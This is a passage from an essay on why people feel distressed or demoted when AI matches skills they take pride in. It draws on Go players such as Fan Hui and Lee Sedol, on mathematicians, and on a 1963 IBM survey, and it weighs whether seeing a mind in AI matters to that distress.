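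People aren't always distressed when AI matches their skill. The Chinese painters who came to rate AI much more highly at reproducing artistic styles also came to see less risk in it. A survey of how common the angst is would have to ask people which skill they are proud of, how well AI does it, and how they would feel about the skill if their income were safe.

### An alien mind or a capable tool

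People in IBM's 1963 survey felt demoted because they believed the computer could think, but Go players and mathematicians can feel demoted without believing this about AI. Hajin Lee described the winning method in mechanical terms, as chips and a trained network. The young mathematicians worried about job offers, lost discoveries and proofs they hadn't earned, and none of these worries requires AI to feel, want or plan anything.

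Fan Hui, the European Go champion, lost to AlphaGo some months before Lee Sedol did, but showed no sign of angst. He told Scientific American that if nobody had told him it was a computer, he might have taken it for "a little strange, but a very strong player, a real person". He wasn't happy to lose, but he planned to study the games and thought the experience would be good for his future.

Evidence from two Go players can't prove that perceiving a mind in AI makes no difference to angst. A commenter on antti's post raised a good objection by asking whether players would have admired a human who suddenly played like AlphaGo. They probably would have, which suggests that the winner being a machine matters. But there are reasons for this that have nothing to do with minds. A human champion ages, has bad days and eventually loses to a younger player, so other players can still hope to be next.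 A program can be copied onto any laptop, and next year's version will be stronger.

The angst seems to require both a capable machine and a skill on which people have built their sense of worth. Cranes can lift more than weightlifters, but this hasn't caused weightlifters similar distress. Go players and mathematicians are especially vulnerable because people saw their skills as evidence of what a human mind could do. Mathematicians may be in a worse position, because a theorem needs to be proved only once, whereas a Go player still needs a human opponent for the next tournament. In chess, as vazquez nunez notes, computers have taken few jobs from people, and spectators have little interest in watching them play each other.
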